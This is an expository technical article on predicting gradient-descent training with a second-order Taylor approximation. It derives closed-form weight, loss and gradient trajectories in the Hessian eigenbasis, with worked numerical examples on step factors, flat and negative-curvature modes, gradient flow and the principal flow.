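# Predicting gradient descent with a quadratic approximation: closed-form trajectories in the Hessian eigenbasis

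## Background: gradient descent, curvature and the quadratic approximation

Gradient descent is an iterative method for finding low points of a function. Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested it in 1847, and today almost every neural network learns by some variant of it. For a network, the function is the loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples when its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, have the values θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

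θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate. For a deep network, there is generally no formula for θₜ, so the only sure way to find the weights after a thousand steps is to run them all, computing a new gradient at each. On a quadratic loss, however, the whole trajectory has a closed form. Because a smooth loss is approximately quadratic near any given point, this closed form can also predict real training from a chosen point for some number of steps.

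One weight is enough to see the mechanism. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, begin with the loss L(θ) = ½Sθ², whose second derivative, or curvature, is S everywhere. The gradient is Sθ, so a step gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηSθₜ = (1 − ηS) θₜ

Each step multiplies the weight by the same step factor, 1 − ηS. For example, if S = 4 and the weight θ starts at −2, then η = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.6, and the weight goes −2, −1.2, −0.72, approaching the minimum at zero. With η = 0.45 the factor is −0.8, so the weight crosses the minimum at every step but still converges (−2, 1.6, −1.28). With η = 0.6 the factor is −1.4, and the weight diverges (−2, 2.8, −3.92). The weight converges when η is below 2/S, which is 0.5 here, and diverges when η is above it.

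### The Taylor expansion and its gradient

Real losses are not quadratic, but a second-order Taylor expansion replaces one by a quadratic near a chosen point θ₀, the expansion point:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀) + g₀ᵀ(θ − θ₀) + ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀)

Here g₀ and H are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss at θ₀. As θ approaches θ₀, the error shrinks faster than the square of the distance between them, but this doesn't bound the error far from θ₀.

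Now differentiate the right-hand side with respect to θ. The constant disappears and the linear term leaves g₀. In the last term each weight appears twice, once in each factor, and because H is symmetric the two contributions are equal and cancel the ½. What remains is

g(θ) = g₀ + H(θ − θ₀)

The gradient of the approximation is affine in the weights, since it is a fixed vector plus a fixed matrix times the displacement. Grosse explains this another way in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Toronto. The Hessian is the Jacobian of the gradient (its matrix of first derivatives), so expanding the loss to second order is the same as expanding the gradient to first order.

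Everything later depends on this one fact. Put the affine gradient into the gradient descent step and subtract θ₀ from both sides:

θₜ₊₁ − θ₀ = (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ₀) − ηg₀

Each step applies the same matrix and the same vector, so repeated steps reduce to powers of I − ηH. Grosse simplifies the calculation by expanding around a stationary point, where g₀ is zero and the last term drops out. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the expansion can be taken at any point in weight space, and the natural choice for forecasting training is a checkpoint in the middle of a run, where the gradient is not zero.

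The quadratic approximation can become inaccurate as the weights move away from their starting point. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the one-weight function L(θ) = θ cos(0.15πθ), with gradient descent starting at θ = 10. At that point the gradient is 4.71 and the second derivative is 0.94, so the approximate gradient is 4.71 + 0.94(θ − 10). One step with η = 0.1 takes the weight to 9.53, where the approximate gradient is 4.27 and the true one is 4.16, an error of under three per cent. The true function has its minimum at 7.27, but the approximate gradient there is still 2.14, and the fitted parabola has its minimum at 5. The approximation fails because the curvature rises from 0.94 at the starting point to 1.81 at the true minimum. The recursion assumes that H stays fixed at its starting value, which does not hold in real training.

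### What the Hessian describes

For a network with n weights the Hessian has n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j measures how fast the gradient for weight i changes as weight j moves, and in general every weight affects every other. Eigenvectors undo the tangle. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions v that it only stretches, Hv = λv, and the stretch λ, the eigenvalue, is the curvature of the loss along v. Starting at θ₀ and moving a distance s along a unit eigenvector, the approximate loss is

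L(θ₀) + s (g₀ᵀv) + ½ λ s²

which is a one-weight problem. Other eigenvectors do not enter. So the quadratic approximation of a network with a million weights is a million separate one-weight problems, each with its own step factor 1 − ηλ. A mode is one eigenvector together with its eigenvalue.

Large positive curvature means a steep-sided valley, where the gradient changes quickly and a long step overshoots, while small positive curvature means a long shallow slope. Dive into Deep Learning combines the two in the function 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², with curvatures 0.2 and 4. As in the one-weight case above, gradient descent does not converge along the steep direction at a learning rate of 0.5 or more. Below 0.5, the distance from the minimum along the shallow direction shrinks by less than a tenth per step. At η = 0.45, it takes 49 steps to reduce the distance along both directions to less than 1% of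 its starting value.

The ratio can be much larger than twenty to one. Grosse trained a small linear autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it, with a penalty that favours one orientation of the compressed code. At the optimum, the curvature was 1.36 in the direction that rescales the weights and 0.0004 in a direction that rotates the code, a ratio of more than three thousand. Accordingly, the loss came close to its minimum very quickly during training, but the code took far longer to reach the correct rotation.

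If the curvature along a direction is zero, the slope in that direction stays constant as the weights move, though it is not necessarily zero. If the slope is also zero, the loss is flat to second order and its shape depends on higher derivatives, as with −θ⁴ at the origin. If the slope is not zero, each step moves the weights the same distance along that direction, η times the slope, as long as the approximation holds.

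Along a direction of negative curvature, the loss bends downwards. The step factor exceeds 1, so the gradient grows as the weights descend and each step is longer than the one before. The quadratic has no minimum in that direction, so the predicted loss falls without limit, which cannot be right for long. A point with zero gradient and Hessian eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle, like the origin of x² − y². Away from stationary points, the signs of the eigenvalues only describe which way the surface bends.

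According to Grosse, the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many at or near zero. The zeros arise because the network has more weights than the task determines. Large negative eigenvalues occur at the start of training, but the optimiser descends quickly in those directions and they soon vanish. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate η, because gradient descent on the quadratic oscillates with growing amplitude if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

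### Splitting the Hessian: the Gauss-Newton matrix

A network's loss is a composition. The network turns weights and an input into outputs z (for a classifier or a language model, the raw scores before they become probabilities), and a simple function ℓ compares z with the right answer. With a single weight and a single output z = f(θ), applying the chain rule twice gives

L″ = ℓ″(z) · f′(θ)² + ℓ′(z) · f″(θ)

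The general version has the same two parts. Write J for the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, and C for the Hessian of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For each training example,

H = JᵀCJ + Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂zₐ) ∇²zₐ

and the full Hessian averages this over the examples. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. It carries the curvature of the loss function and only the first derivatives of the network. The remainder carries the network's own curvature, weighted by how much the loss would change if each output moved.

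G has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses. For any direction v, vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀC(Jv), so the curvature of G along v is the curvature of ℓ along the change in outputs that v produces. If ℓ never curves downwards, vᵀGv is never negative. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) gives C for the two standard cases. For squared error, ½‖z − y‖², C is the identity matrix, so vᵀGv is the squared length of Jv. For cross-entropy, C is diag(σ) − σσᵀ, where σ is the vector of predicted probabilities. For any vector u, uᵀCu is then Σσₐuₐ² − (Σσₐuₐ)², which is the variance of the entries of u under the predicted probabilities and so is never negative. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general result that G is positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, for every network as long as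 ℓ is convex.

All of the Hessian's negative curvature comes from the remainder, which *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls the "non-convex contribution". Dangel and colleagues work out the Hessian and G for the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x₁)² + α(x₂ − x₁²)², a standard test problem that can be written as a squared error on two outputs. With α = 10, at the point (0, 1), the true curvature along x₁ is −38, while G gives +2. At the minimum, (1, 1), the two matrices are equal because both outputs match their targets, so the weights on the remainder are zero.

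Under squared error, as in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024), the remainder H − G between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix depends on both the residual (the difference between output and target) and the curvature of the network. Grosse stresses that a zero remainder requires the loss to be at its minimum on every training example, not just on average. A network too small to fit its data therefore has H ≠ G even at its global optimum. The same is largely true of a language model, since no model can be certain of every next word. The size of the remainder in practice has to be measured.

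### Two meanings of "linearised"

The derivation above linearises the recursion of the weights. The loss becomes quadratic, its gradient becomes affine, and each gradient descent step becomes a linear map plus a constant. Much of the literature uses the same word for a different operation, which is to replace the network's output by its first-order expansion in the weights,

f_lin(θ) = f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀)

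and to keep the original loss function on top. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that under squared error and a small enough learning rate this linearised network tracks the real one ever more closely as its hidden layers widen.

Under squared error, the linearized network's loss ½‖f_lin(θ) − y‖² is exactly quadratic in the weights, with the constant Hessian JᵀJ = G, so gradient descent on it follows the recursion above with G in place of H. Lee and colleagues could therefore calculate the weights and outputs at any time without running gradient descent. Their forecast still differs from one that uses the full Hessian, because G omits the remainder.

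Under cross-entropy, linearising a classifier's output differs from taking a quadratic approximation of its loss. Consider a two-class classifier whose score for the correct class is its weight, z = θ, with loss log(1 + e^(−θ)). Linearising the output changes nothing because it is already linear. At θ = 0 the gradient is −½ and the curvature is ¼, so the quadratic approximation has its minimum at θ = 2, and gradient descent on it converges there. The slope of the actual loss is −0.12 at θ = 2 and never reaches zero, so gradient descent on that loss increases the weight indefinitely. When Lee and colleagues trained linearised networks on handwritten digits, some of the scores grew indefinitely under cross-entropy, whereas under squared error they converged to their targets.

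So a linearised network under cross-entropy needs a further expansion, this time of the loss, before the closed form applies. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, built an optimiser on each version and trained language models of up to 150 million weights. One optimiser minimised the original loss of the linearised model at each step, the other its quadratic approximation. From their results they concluded that the higher-order terms of the loss may matter little for the speed of training. That is encouraging for the quadratic, though their method draws a new approximation after every update, and a forecast has to live with a single one. (The word "quadratic" needs care as well: in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) it is the network's output that gets a second-order expansion,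 and the resulting loss is not quadratic in the weights.)

### What a prediction needs and what it returns

The closed form requires the gradient g₀ and the curvature at the expansion point, the learning rate η and the number of steps t. Computing the gradient takes one pass of backpropagation over the data that define the loss. Curvature takes the most computation. For a model with 150 million weights, the Hessian H has more than 10¹⁶ entries, so in practice people compute products of H with chosen vectors instead of writing out the full matrix. Each product takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

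The formula gives the displacement of the weights after t steps, which determines the gradient at that point and, through the Taylor expansion, the loss. For the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂² with starting point (−5, −2), the inputs are g₀ = (−1, −8), curvatures 0.2 and 4, η = 0.45 and t = 30. The predicted weights are about (−0.3, −0.002), and the predicted loss falls from 10.5 to about 0.009. The prediction is exact here because the function is quadratic. The same arithmetic applies to a neural network, whose architecture and training data enter the calculation only through g₀ and H.

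## Deriving the weights after t steps

On the quadratic approximation, each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement θₜ − θ₀ by I − ηH and then adds −ηg₀. If the quadratic has a stationary point, measuring displacement from that point instead removes the added term, so t steps multiply the displacement by (I − ηH)ᵗ. Summing the contributions of −ηg₀ over the t steps takes a little more algebra but works whether or not a stationary point exists.

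### Measuring from a stationary point

The better origin is a stationary point of the quadratic, a point θ* where the approximate gradient is zero:

g₀ + H(θ* − θ₀) = 0

Since the left-hand side is zero, subtracting it from the approximate gradient at any other point θ changes nothing except the appearance of the formula. Both g₀ and Hθ₀ cancel:

g(θ) = [g₀ + H(θ − θ₀)] − [g₀ + H(θ* − θ₀)] = H(θ − θ*)

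The gradient descent step is then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηH(θₜ − θ*)

and subtracting θ* from both sides gives

θₜ₊₁ − θ* = (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ*)

There is no added vector any more. The first step multiplies the starting offset θ₀ − θ* by I − ηH, the next step multiplies the result by the same matrix, and after t steps

θₜ − θ* = (I − ηH)ᵗ (θ₀ − θ*)

This is the stationary-point formula. It is much older than neural networks. Saad (2019), in *Iterative Methods for Linear Systems of Equations*, describes a paper of 1910 in which Richardson solved the large linear systems that arise from finite-difference versions of partial differential equations. Solving such a system is the same problem as finding the point where the gradient of a quadratic is zero. Richardson allowed a different step size at every step, so in the notation used here the result is a product instead of a power:

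θₜ − θ* = (I − ηₜ₋₁H) ⋯ (I − η₁H)(I − η₀H)(θ₀ − θ*)

Every factor contains the same H, so the order of the factors doesn't matter, and the closed form also covers a learning-rate schedule without extra work. Richardson wanted step sizes that keep this product small for all eigenvalues at once. He found a set of seven by trial, without using the polynomials Chebyshev had introduced in 1854, which give the best choice. The constant-step version also goes back to Landweber (1951), *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*. Landweber's iteration is gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model, ½‖Ax − y‖², which has Hessian AᵀA.

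Modern textbook derivations make assumptions that guarantee θ* exists. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) assumes an invertible Hessian. The lecture notes *Optimization with gradient methods* (Chizat, 2020) treat least squares with a data matrix that leaves no direction flat, so there is exactly one minimum. At a checkpoint in the middle of a training run, θ* may not exist, and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the recursion around θ* only after supposing that the quadratic has a stationary point.

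### A formula that needs no stationary point

The simplest quadratic without a stationary point is L(θ) = θ, whose gradient is 1 everywhere. In general, a quadratic loss has no stationary point θ* whenever its slope is non-zero along some direction of zero curvature.

To handle this case, keep θ₀ as the origin and write dₜ for θₜ − θ₀ and M for I − ηH. The recursion is dₜ₊₁ = Mdₜ − ηg₀, and it starts from d₀ = 0. The first few steps are

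d₁ = −ηg₀

d₂ = Md₁ − ηg₀ = −η(I + M)g₀

d₃ = Md₂ − ηg₀ = −η(I + M + M²)g₀

Each step multiplies the existing terms by M and puts a new I at the front. After t steps, with k running from 0 to t − 1,

θₜ = θ₀ − η Σₖ (I − ηH)ᵏ g₀

This is the sum formula. Its inputs are the gradient and Hessian at the expansion point, both of which are available at a checkpoint, and it contains no inverse. (The term with index k is also the gradient that step k + 1 uses, which the next section takes up.)

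When H is invertible the two formulas agree. Multiplying the sum by I − M makes neighbouring terms cancel and leaves I − Mᵗ. Since I − M = ηH, it follows that

θₜ = θ₀ − H⁻¹(I − (I − ηH)ᵗ)g₀

and inserting θ* = θ₀ − H⁻¹g₀ gives back the stationary-point formula. For a matrix with zero eigenvalues, *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026) proves the corresponding result in two pieces. In H's notation, directions with non-zero curvature keep the expression above, with a pseudo-inverse in place of H⁻¹ (it inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone). The flat directions contribute −ηt times the part of g₀ that lies in them, which is plain drift at constant speed.

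At a checkpoint, an eigenvalue of exactly zero with a slope along it would be a coincidence, but eigenvalues very close to zero can be expected, and they make the stationary-point formula numerically inaccurate. For example, a mode with slope 1 and curvature 10⁻⁸ has its stationary point 10⁸ away. With η = 0.15, ten steps move the weight by 1.5, which the formula computes as the difference of two numbers near 10⁸. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds the step factor 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to exactly 1, and the formula returns a displacement of zero. The sum formula adds ten terms of 0.15 and gets 1.5.

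If some eigenvalues are negative and none are zero, θ* exists and the stationary-point formula is still correct, but θ* is a saddle or a maximum. Gradient descent moves away from θ* along the directions of negative curvature, so it would be wrong to describe the run as an approach to θ*. A checkpoint also doesn't contain θ*, and finding it requires solving a linear system in H, which can be harder than making the forecast.

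*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Gauss-Newton matrix G as the curvature matrix. G has no negative eigenvalues, so the local model of a language model's loss has no directions of negative curvature along which it could fall without limit. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the local model also has a stationary point, provided that G and g₀ come from the same examples. If G has zero curvature along v, a small move along v leaves every output unchanged to first order or, under cross-entropy, shifts all of an example's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Either way, the loss has no slope along v. G still has nearly flat directions, so the rounding problem remains.

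### One mode at a time

The sum formula still contains powers of a matrix with as many rows as the network has weights. In the eigenbasis these become powers of ordinary numbers. Let v be a unit eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, and let c = vᵀg₀ be the slope along it at the expansion point. Since Hv = λv,

(I − ηH)v = (1 − ηλ)v

and applying the matrix k times multiplies v by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. The displacement along v after t steps is therefore a geometric series:

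s = −ηc Σₖ (1 − ηλ)ᵏ = −c · (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)/λ

Adding sv over all the eigenvectors gives θₜ − θ₀. The predicted weights for the two-weight valley at the end of the previous section come from this sum. For example, along the shallow direction c = −1 and λ = 0.2, so 30 steps with a factor of 0.91 move the weight by 5 × (1 − 0.059) = 4.7, from −5 to about −0.3.

The division by λ looks dangerous when λ is near zero, but it isn't. For small λ,

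(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ 1 − ηλt + ½t(t − 1)η²λ²

so that

s ≈ −ηtc · (1 − ½(t − 1)ηλ)

which tends to −ηtc as λ goes to zero. This is the constant drift again. The correction term also shows how long a nearly flat mode goes on behaving like a flat one: until t is comparable to 1/(η|λ|). At the other extreme, if the step factor lies between −1 and 1 and t is large, the power vanishes and s approaches −c/λ, the jump to the bottom of the parabola that Newton's method would make in one go. Gradient descent gets through this transition early in the steep modes and late in the shallow ones.

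In floating point, the expression for s is inaccurate for tiny λ because the numerator rounds to zero, as in the example above. When ηλ < 1, a more accurate form is s = c · expm1(t · log1p(−ηλ))/λ. Most numerical libraries provide the two functions, log1p(x) = log(1 + x) and expm1(x) = eˣ − 1, and both are accurate near x = 0. The case λ = 0 is handled separately, with s = −ηtc.

The loss separates in the same way. A displacement s along v changes the approximate loss by cs + ½λs². Inserting the expression for s, with r = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, gives

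cs + ½λs² = −(c²/λ)(1 − r) + ½(c²/λ)(1 − r)² = −c²(1 − r²)/(2λ)

and summing over the modes,

L(θₜ) ≈ L(θ₀) − Σᵢ cᵢ² · (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ)/(2λᵢ)

A flat mode contributes −ηtc², so its part of the loss falls in a straight line. When a stationary point exists, there is a more familiar version in terms of the starting offsets aᵢ, the distances from θ* along each eigenvector:

L(θₜ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ Σᵢ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ aᵢ²

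Goh and Chizat both omit the ½ from this sum, although both start with a loss that includes it. Their formulas therefore give twice the computed loss.

### Step factors and the 2/η threshold

How a mode behaves depends only on the product ηλ, which sets its step factor.

| ηλ | Step factor | Behaviour of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | above 1 | smooth growth, away from the stationary point |
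| 0 | 1 | constant drift, or no movement if the slope is zero |
| between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | smooth decay towards the minimum |
| 1 | 0 | arrival at the minimum in one step |
| between 1 and 2 | between −1 and 0 | oscillation across the minimum, shrinking |
| 2 | −1 | permanent oscillation between two points |
| above 2 | below −1 | oscillation across the minimum, growing |

If all the eigenvalues are positive, gradient descent converges from every starting point exactly when the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues 20 and 1, for which η must be below 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both modes converge. At η = 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. The shallow mode still converges, slightly faster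 than before, but the steep mode diverges, so the run as a whole diverges.

A mode can grow at both ends of the table. When ηλ > 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher point on the other side, so the predicted loss rises. When λ < 0, the predicted loss falls as the mode grows, so a diverging forecast can at first look like very successful training.

Cohen and colleagues note in a footnote that a quadratic with a negative eigenvalue diverges at every positive learning rate, so staying below the threshold does not prevent divergence in that case. Cai and colleagues write the growth factor as (1 + η|λ|)ᵗ, which shows that a smaller η only slows the divergence.

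### Worked example: three modes and a fourth

Take three modes with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01, and start at distance 1 from the minimum in each. At η = 0.15 the step factors are −0.5, 0.85 and 0.9985. After ten steps the remaining offsets are

(−0.5)¹⁰ = 0.001

0.85¹⁰ = 0.197

0.9985¹⁰ = 0.985

After ten steps, the steep mode has crossed its minimum ten times and nearly converged, while the shallow mode has covered 1.5% of the distance to its minimum. The offset falls below 0.01 after 7 steps in the steep mode, 29 in the middle mode and 3,068 in the shallow mode.

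The loss, by contrast, starts at ½(10 + 1 + 0.01) = 5.505 and falls by 99.6 per cent to 0.024 in ten steps, because the offset in the shallow mode hardly affects it. The middle mode then accounts for about 80 per cent of the remaining loss. By step 30 its share is below one per cent, and from then on the loss falls slowly, at the rate of the shallow mode. Grosse's autoencoder showed the same pattern.

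A learning rate of 0.21 exceeds the limit of 2/10 = 0.2 set by the steepest mode. At exactly 0.2, that mode's offset would alternate between 1 and −1 forever, keeping the loss at 5 or above. At 0.21, the offset is multiplied by −1.1 at each step and reaches 2.59 after ten steps. The other two offsets are 0.095 and 0.979, both smaller than at η = 0.15, but the loss is now 33.6, six times its starting value.

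The last example returns to η = 0.15 and adds a fourth mode with curvature −0.1, which also starts at an offset of 1 from its stationary point. Each step multiplies the offset by 1.015, so it doubles about every 47 steps. It reaches 1.16 after 10 steps, which would be easy to overlook in practice, and 4.4 after 100, when the mode's contribution to the loss has gone from −0.05 to −0.98. With a learning rate of 0.015, the factor is 1.0015 and the offset takes about a thousand steps to reach 4.4. A ten-step forecast could ignore this mode, but at the original learning rate the predicted offset after a thousand steps would be nearly three million.

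### Gradient flow

Theoretical work often replaces gradient descent by a continuous process called gradient flow, in which the weights move along the negative gradient at every instant:

dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ)

Gradient descent with learning rate η is a crude way of simulating this equation in time steps of length η, so t steps correspond to the time τ = ηt. On a quadratic, the offset x in one mode obeys dx/dτ = −λx. Its solution is exponential, and after the time equivalent of t steps the starting offset has been multiplied by

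exp(−ηλt)

where gradient descent has (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. Likewise the displacement from the expansion point is −c(1 − exp(−ηλt))/λ. For small ηλ the two are nearly equal, since exp(−ηλ) ≈ 1 − ηλ. The difference in the exponent is about ½(ηλ)² per step, so over t steps it matters once t(ηλ)² is no longer small.

The table shows how much of a starting offset of 1 remains after ten steps, or after the equivalent time. The last column is for a corrected flow, explained in the next part.

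| Curvature λ | η | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| −0.1 | 0.15 | 1.161 | 1.162 | 1.161 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.197 | 0.223 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.59 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Gradient flow approximates gradient descent very well in the shallow and slightly negative modes, and tolerably at ηλ = 0.15, but it fails in the steep mode. The flow multiplies the offset by an exponential, which is always positive, so it cannot cross the minimum, and it converges for every positive λ. For the last row, it predicts that the offset has nearly vanished when gradient descent has more than doubled it. Even when gradient descent converges, the flow shrinks the offset more per step once ηλ exceeds about 1.28.

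### The principal flow

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, looked for a continuous flow that does reproduce these effects. They used backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics that adds terms to the differential equation, in increasing powers of the learning rate, to bring its solution closer to the discrete steps. The first correction, which Barrett and Dherin published in 2021, multiplies gradient flow's speed in each mode by 1 + ½ηλ, which gives the corrected flow in the table. This flow is clearly more accurate than gradient flow at ηλ = 0.15, but less accurate for the steep mode, where gradient flow already approaches the minimum too fast and the correction speeds it up further.

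Higher corrections don't cure this. Rosca and colleagues show that the terms containing only the gradient and the Hessian form the series 1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ)²/3 + …, with a minus sign in front. For a positive λ every term pushes the weight towards the minimum, so wherever the series stops, the flow converges. The complete series, on the other hand, has a sum when ηλ is between −1 and 1, namely log(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ). They take this expression as the definition for all values of ηλ and call the result the principal flow:

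dθ/dτ = Σᵢ [log(1 − ηλᵢ)/(ηλᵢ)] (vᵢᵀ∇L) vᵢ

For gradient flow, the bracket would be −1 in every mode. For the principal flow, it tends to −1 as λ goes to zero, so it stays finite in flat directions.

On a quadratic it is exact, as one line of algebra confirms. The slope at offset x is λx, so the λ in the denominator cancels and dx/dτ = (log(1 − ηλ)/η) · x. The solution is

x(τ) = exp(τ log(1 − ηλ)/η) · x(0)

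At τ = ηt this equals (1 − ηλ)ᵗ x(0), which is what gradient descent gives.

When ηλ exceeds 1 the step factor is negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is complex:

log(1 − ηλ) = log(ηλ − 1) + iπ

A real flow driven by the gradient cannot reproduce the first step in the steep mode of the example, which takes the offset from 1 to −0.5. A continuous path along the real line would have to pass through 0, where the gradient is zero and the flow stops. In the complex plane, the path can go around 0. The term iπ turns the offset through half a circle during each step, while the real part, log(ηλ − 1), changes its length. Halfway through the first step the offset is 0.71i, and at the end it is −0.5, a real number again. The real part is negative for ηλ between 1 and 2, so the spiral shrinks, and positive above 2, so it grows. At ηλ = 1 the logarithm is infinite, because the flow has to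 reach the minimum in a finite time.

The solution that Rosca and colleagues give for a quadratic with a linear term needs care when the expansion point is a checkpoint. In their formula, the linear term contributes an amount proportional to time in every mode, but this is true only of flat modes. In a mode with curvature, one has to measure from the stationary point, as above, and the linear term's contribution levels off if the mode converges.

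On a fixed quadratic, the principal flow predicts nothing that the closed form doesn't already give. It may have an advantage on losses that are not quadratic, where the Hessian in the bracket changes as the weights move. Rosca and colleagues tested this by training a small network on random inputs with random labels and measuring the distance between its weights and those that each flow predicted. The principal flow stayed closest over the first iterations. Over longer stretches, its error built up when the sharpness was above 2/η, probably because the weights it predicts do not return to real values at the end of each step when the loss is not exactly quadratic. Simulating it for a large network is infeasible because every step requires all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian.

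## The gradient at a later step

The gradient follows a simpler recursion than the weights. Because the approximate gradient is affine, two successive gradients differ by H times the step between them, and that step is −ηgₜ. Therefore

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − ηHgₜ = (I − ηH)gₜ

and after t steps

gₜ = (I − ηH)ᵗ g₀

No constant enters at any step, so the formula holds whether or not the quadratic has a stationary point. (Adding up the steps −ηgₖ gives back the sum formula for the weights.) Along a unit eigenvector with curvature λ and starting slope c, the slope after t steps is

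(1 − ηλ)ᵗ c

Slopes therefore decay, alternate in sign or grow by the same step factors as offsets do.

### Why the gradient turns towards flatter directions

The slope in a mode is its curvature times its offset from the minimum. If all the offsets are equal, the steepest mode has the largest slope, but that slope usually shrinks fastest. The three-mode example has curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01 and starts at offset 1 in each mode, so its first gradient is (10, 1, 0.01). At η = 0.15, the gradient changes as follows.

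| Step | Steep slope | Middle slope | Shallow slope | Cosine with first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.0100 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.0100 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.197 | 0.0099 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0076 | 0.0096 | 0.06 |

The first step overshoots in the steep mode, so the second gradient points almost exactly opposite to the first. After ten steps, the slope in the steep mode is no larger than in the shallow one, the slope in the middle mode dominates, and the gradient is about 81 degrees from its initial direction. The shallow slope overtakes the middle one at step 29. The gradient's length falls fifty-fold in the first ten steps, but the weight in the shallow mode hardly moves, so a small gradient is poor evidence that the weights are near the minimum.

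In general, the mode whose step factor is largest in absolute value eventually dominates the gradient. If all the curvatures are positive and η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), that is the flattest mode. If η is between this value and 2/λ_max, the run still converges, but the steepest mode shrinks most slowly, so the gradient eventually lies mostly along that mode and changes sign at each step. The two limits are 0.1998 and 0.2 in the example, and they are nearly equal for a network with curvatures near zero.

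Bégout, Bolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient extremals, talwegs, valleys, and directional alignment for generic gradient descent* that this is the power method, which finds an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix, here I − ηH. They also give the speed of the turn. At η = 0.15, the misalignment in the example is multiplied by 0.851 at each step, which is the middle step factor divided by the shallow one. At η = 0.195, it is multiplied by 0.952, because the steep mode, with a step factor of −0.95, now decays more slowly than the middle one. A higher learning rate can therefore slow the turn.

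They prove that the same alignment occurs near a minimum of a smooth non-quadratic function, from almost every nearby starting point, if the Hessian's eigenvalues there are positive and distinct. But the quadratic approximation can badly mispredict how fast the alignment happens. Their counterexample is ½λ₁x₁² + ½λ₂x₂² + ax₁²x₂ with λ₂ more than twice λ₁. The cubic term keeps pushing the weights along the steep direction x₂ while x₁ is nonzero, so under gradient flow the misalignment decays at the rate λ₁ instead of the predicted λ₂ − λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 1, that is about a hundred times slower.

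If we add the fourth mode from the previous section, which has curvature −0.1, its slope starts at −0.1 and grows in magnitude by 1.5 per cent per step. From step 13 its slope is the largest of the four in magnitude, and the gradient then points more and more along the direction of negative curvature.

### Powers of the learning rate

A cruder forecast assumes that the gradient keeps its initial value. Under that assumption, ten steps would move the weights in the three-mode example by (−15, −1.5, −0.015), whereas the true displacement is (−0.999, −0.803, −0.0149). The forecast is nearly right in the shallow mode, almost twice too large in the middle one, and about 15 times too large in the steep one.

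Expanding the power of I − ηH with the binomial theorem gives the corrections:

gₜ = g₀ − ηt Hg₀ + η² · t(t − 1)/2 · H²g₀ − …

The series has t + 1 terms and is exact with all of them, so the first two are enough after a single step. For longer forecasts, people often keep only the first two terms, which replaces the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵗ in each mode with 1 − ηtλ. When ηtλ is small, the error is about ½(ηtλ)², which reaches one per cent when ηtλ is about 0.14.

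In the example at t = 10, the product ηtλ is 0.015 in the shallow mode, and the first two terms of the expansion give 0.9850 for a true factor of 0.9851. In the middle mode the product is 1.5, and two terms give −0.5 for a true factor of 0.197, which is wrong even in sign. In the steep mode the product is 15, and two terms give −14 and three give 87 for a true factor of 0.001. The later terms grow to about 2,400 before they cancel.

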